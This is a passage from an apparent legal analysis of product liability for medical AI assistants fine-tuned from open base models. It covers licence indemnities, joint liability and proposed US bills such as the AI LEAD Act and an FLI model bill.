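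The RISE Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would leave more of the liability with professionals. VentureBeat reported that developers who disclose information about their models would be protected from some lawsuits, while doctors would remain subject to the usual malpractice standards. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the protection applies to errors that arise when a "learned professional" uses the AI product to provide professional services, so it would probably not protect the developer of an assistant that patients use alone.

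### What a contract can shift

A base developer can shift much of its financial risk to the medical company by contract, and MedGemma's licence contains three terms that help do this. A disclaimer of all warranties makes it hard for the company to recover its losses if the model's refusals turn out to be fragile. An indemnity makes the company repay the developer for claims by injured people. Restrictions on use let the developer end the licence if the company uses the model for a forbidden purpose.

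A restriction may also help the developer in court, as evidence that it did not intend the model to advise patients. That evidence would be less convincing if the developer had promoted the model to makers of medical chatbots.

These terms do not bind the patient, who never agreed to them. American courts long ago stopped requiring an injured person to have a contract with the manufacturer to sue it. But the patient may have accepted the assistant's own terms of use. Courts are reluctant to enforce limits on compensation for bodily injury from consumer products, but they often enforce arbitration clauses, which would keep the case away from a jury.

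Both an indemnity and a patient's claim against the company are worth only what the company can pay. Suppose a patient's damages are $3 million, and a jury assigns 75% of the fault to the company and 25% to the base developer. The company has $1 million of insurance and no other assets. In the EU, the patient could collect the full amount from the base developer. In states such as Florida that have largely abolished joint liability, the base developer would generally owe only its $750,000 share, so the patient would receive at most $1.75 million.

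### Bills on AI liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (US Senate, 2025) would create a federal right to sue the developers and deployers of AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists it as still in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Under the bill, anyone who designs or produces an AI system is a developer, and design includes fine-tuning and selecting training data. The medical company would therefore be the developer of its assistant. If the base model also counts as an AI system under the bill, the base developer would be liable for defects in that model.

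The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change. But a base developer that publishes its weights under a licence allowing fine-tuning has authorised the change, so it could not use this defence. The patient would still have to prove that the base model was defective when the developer distributed it, which remains difficult if the model refused the request.

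Permission would also matter if a hospital fine-tuned the company's assistant. If the company's terms prohibited this and the tuning changed how the assistant worked, the hospital could be liable as a developer. If the terms allowed it, the hospital might persuade the court to dismiss the claims against it, as long as the company was a party to the case and could pay. The hospital's liability for the same fine-tuning could therefore depend on the licence, even though the danger to patients would be the same.

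The bill does not mention medical devices, but it could reduce the effect of *Riegel* because the device statute restricts state requirements and the bill would create a federal claim. A manufacturer with premarket approval would probably argue that Congress did not mean to override the FDA's decision, and the courts would have to resolve the conflict.

Other federal proposals may do less for such a patient. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). It is unclear whether a patient using an assistant built on a developer's model would count as a third party. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would place a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill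 Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, deals with fine-tuning more directly than other proposals. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered its model and so caused the harm, but "routine fine-tuning" would not count as an alteration. In deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether its refusals were reasonably resistant to removal by fine-tuning. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies indemnify the base developer.

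Despite its title, the bill might apply to the small base model in the invented example. One of its two definitions of a frontier developer requires more than 10²⁶ training operations, about 140 times the estimate for that model. The other has no compute threshold and covers anyone who controls a model that can work across several domains and could cause death without meaningful human control. A court could decide that an 8-billion-parameter model able to recommend a fatal dose meets this second definition.

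The Future of Life Institute argues that base developers have almost exclusive access to the information that determines whether a model is safe, and that their contracts pass liability to companies with limited ability to test the model. The argument is fair for training data and internal evaluations, but less convincing for refusals, which a medical company can test for itself in the finished assistant.

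Making base developers pay could also reduce the supply of models for medicine. Some suppliers of materials and components for medical implants stopped selling to implant makers because the legal risk far outweighed their revenue, and in 1998 Congress protected many such suppliers from product liability claims. That law does not cover software like the medicines assistant. But a base developer that earned little from medical customers, and could no longer make them indemnify it, might prohibit all medical use.
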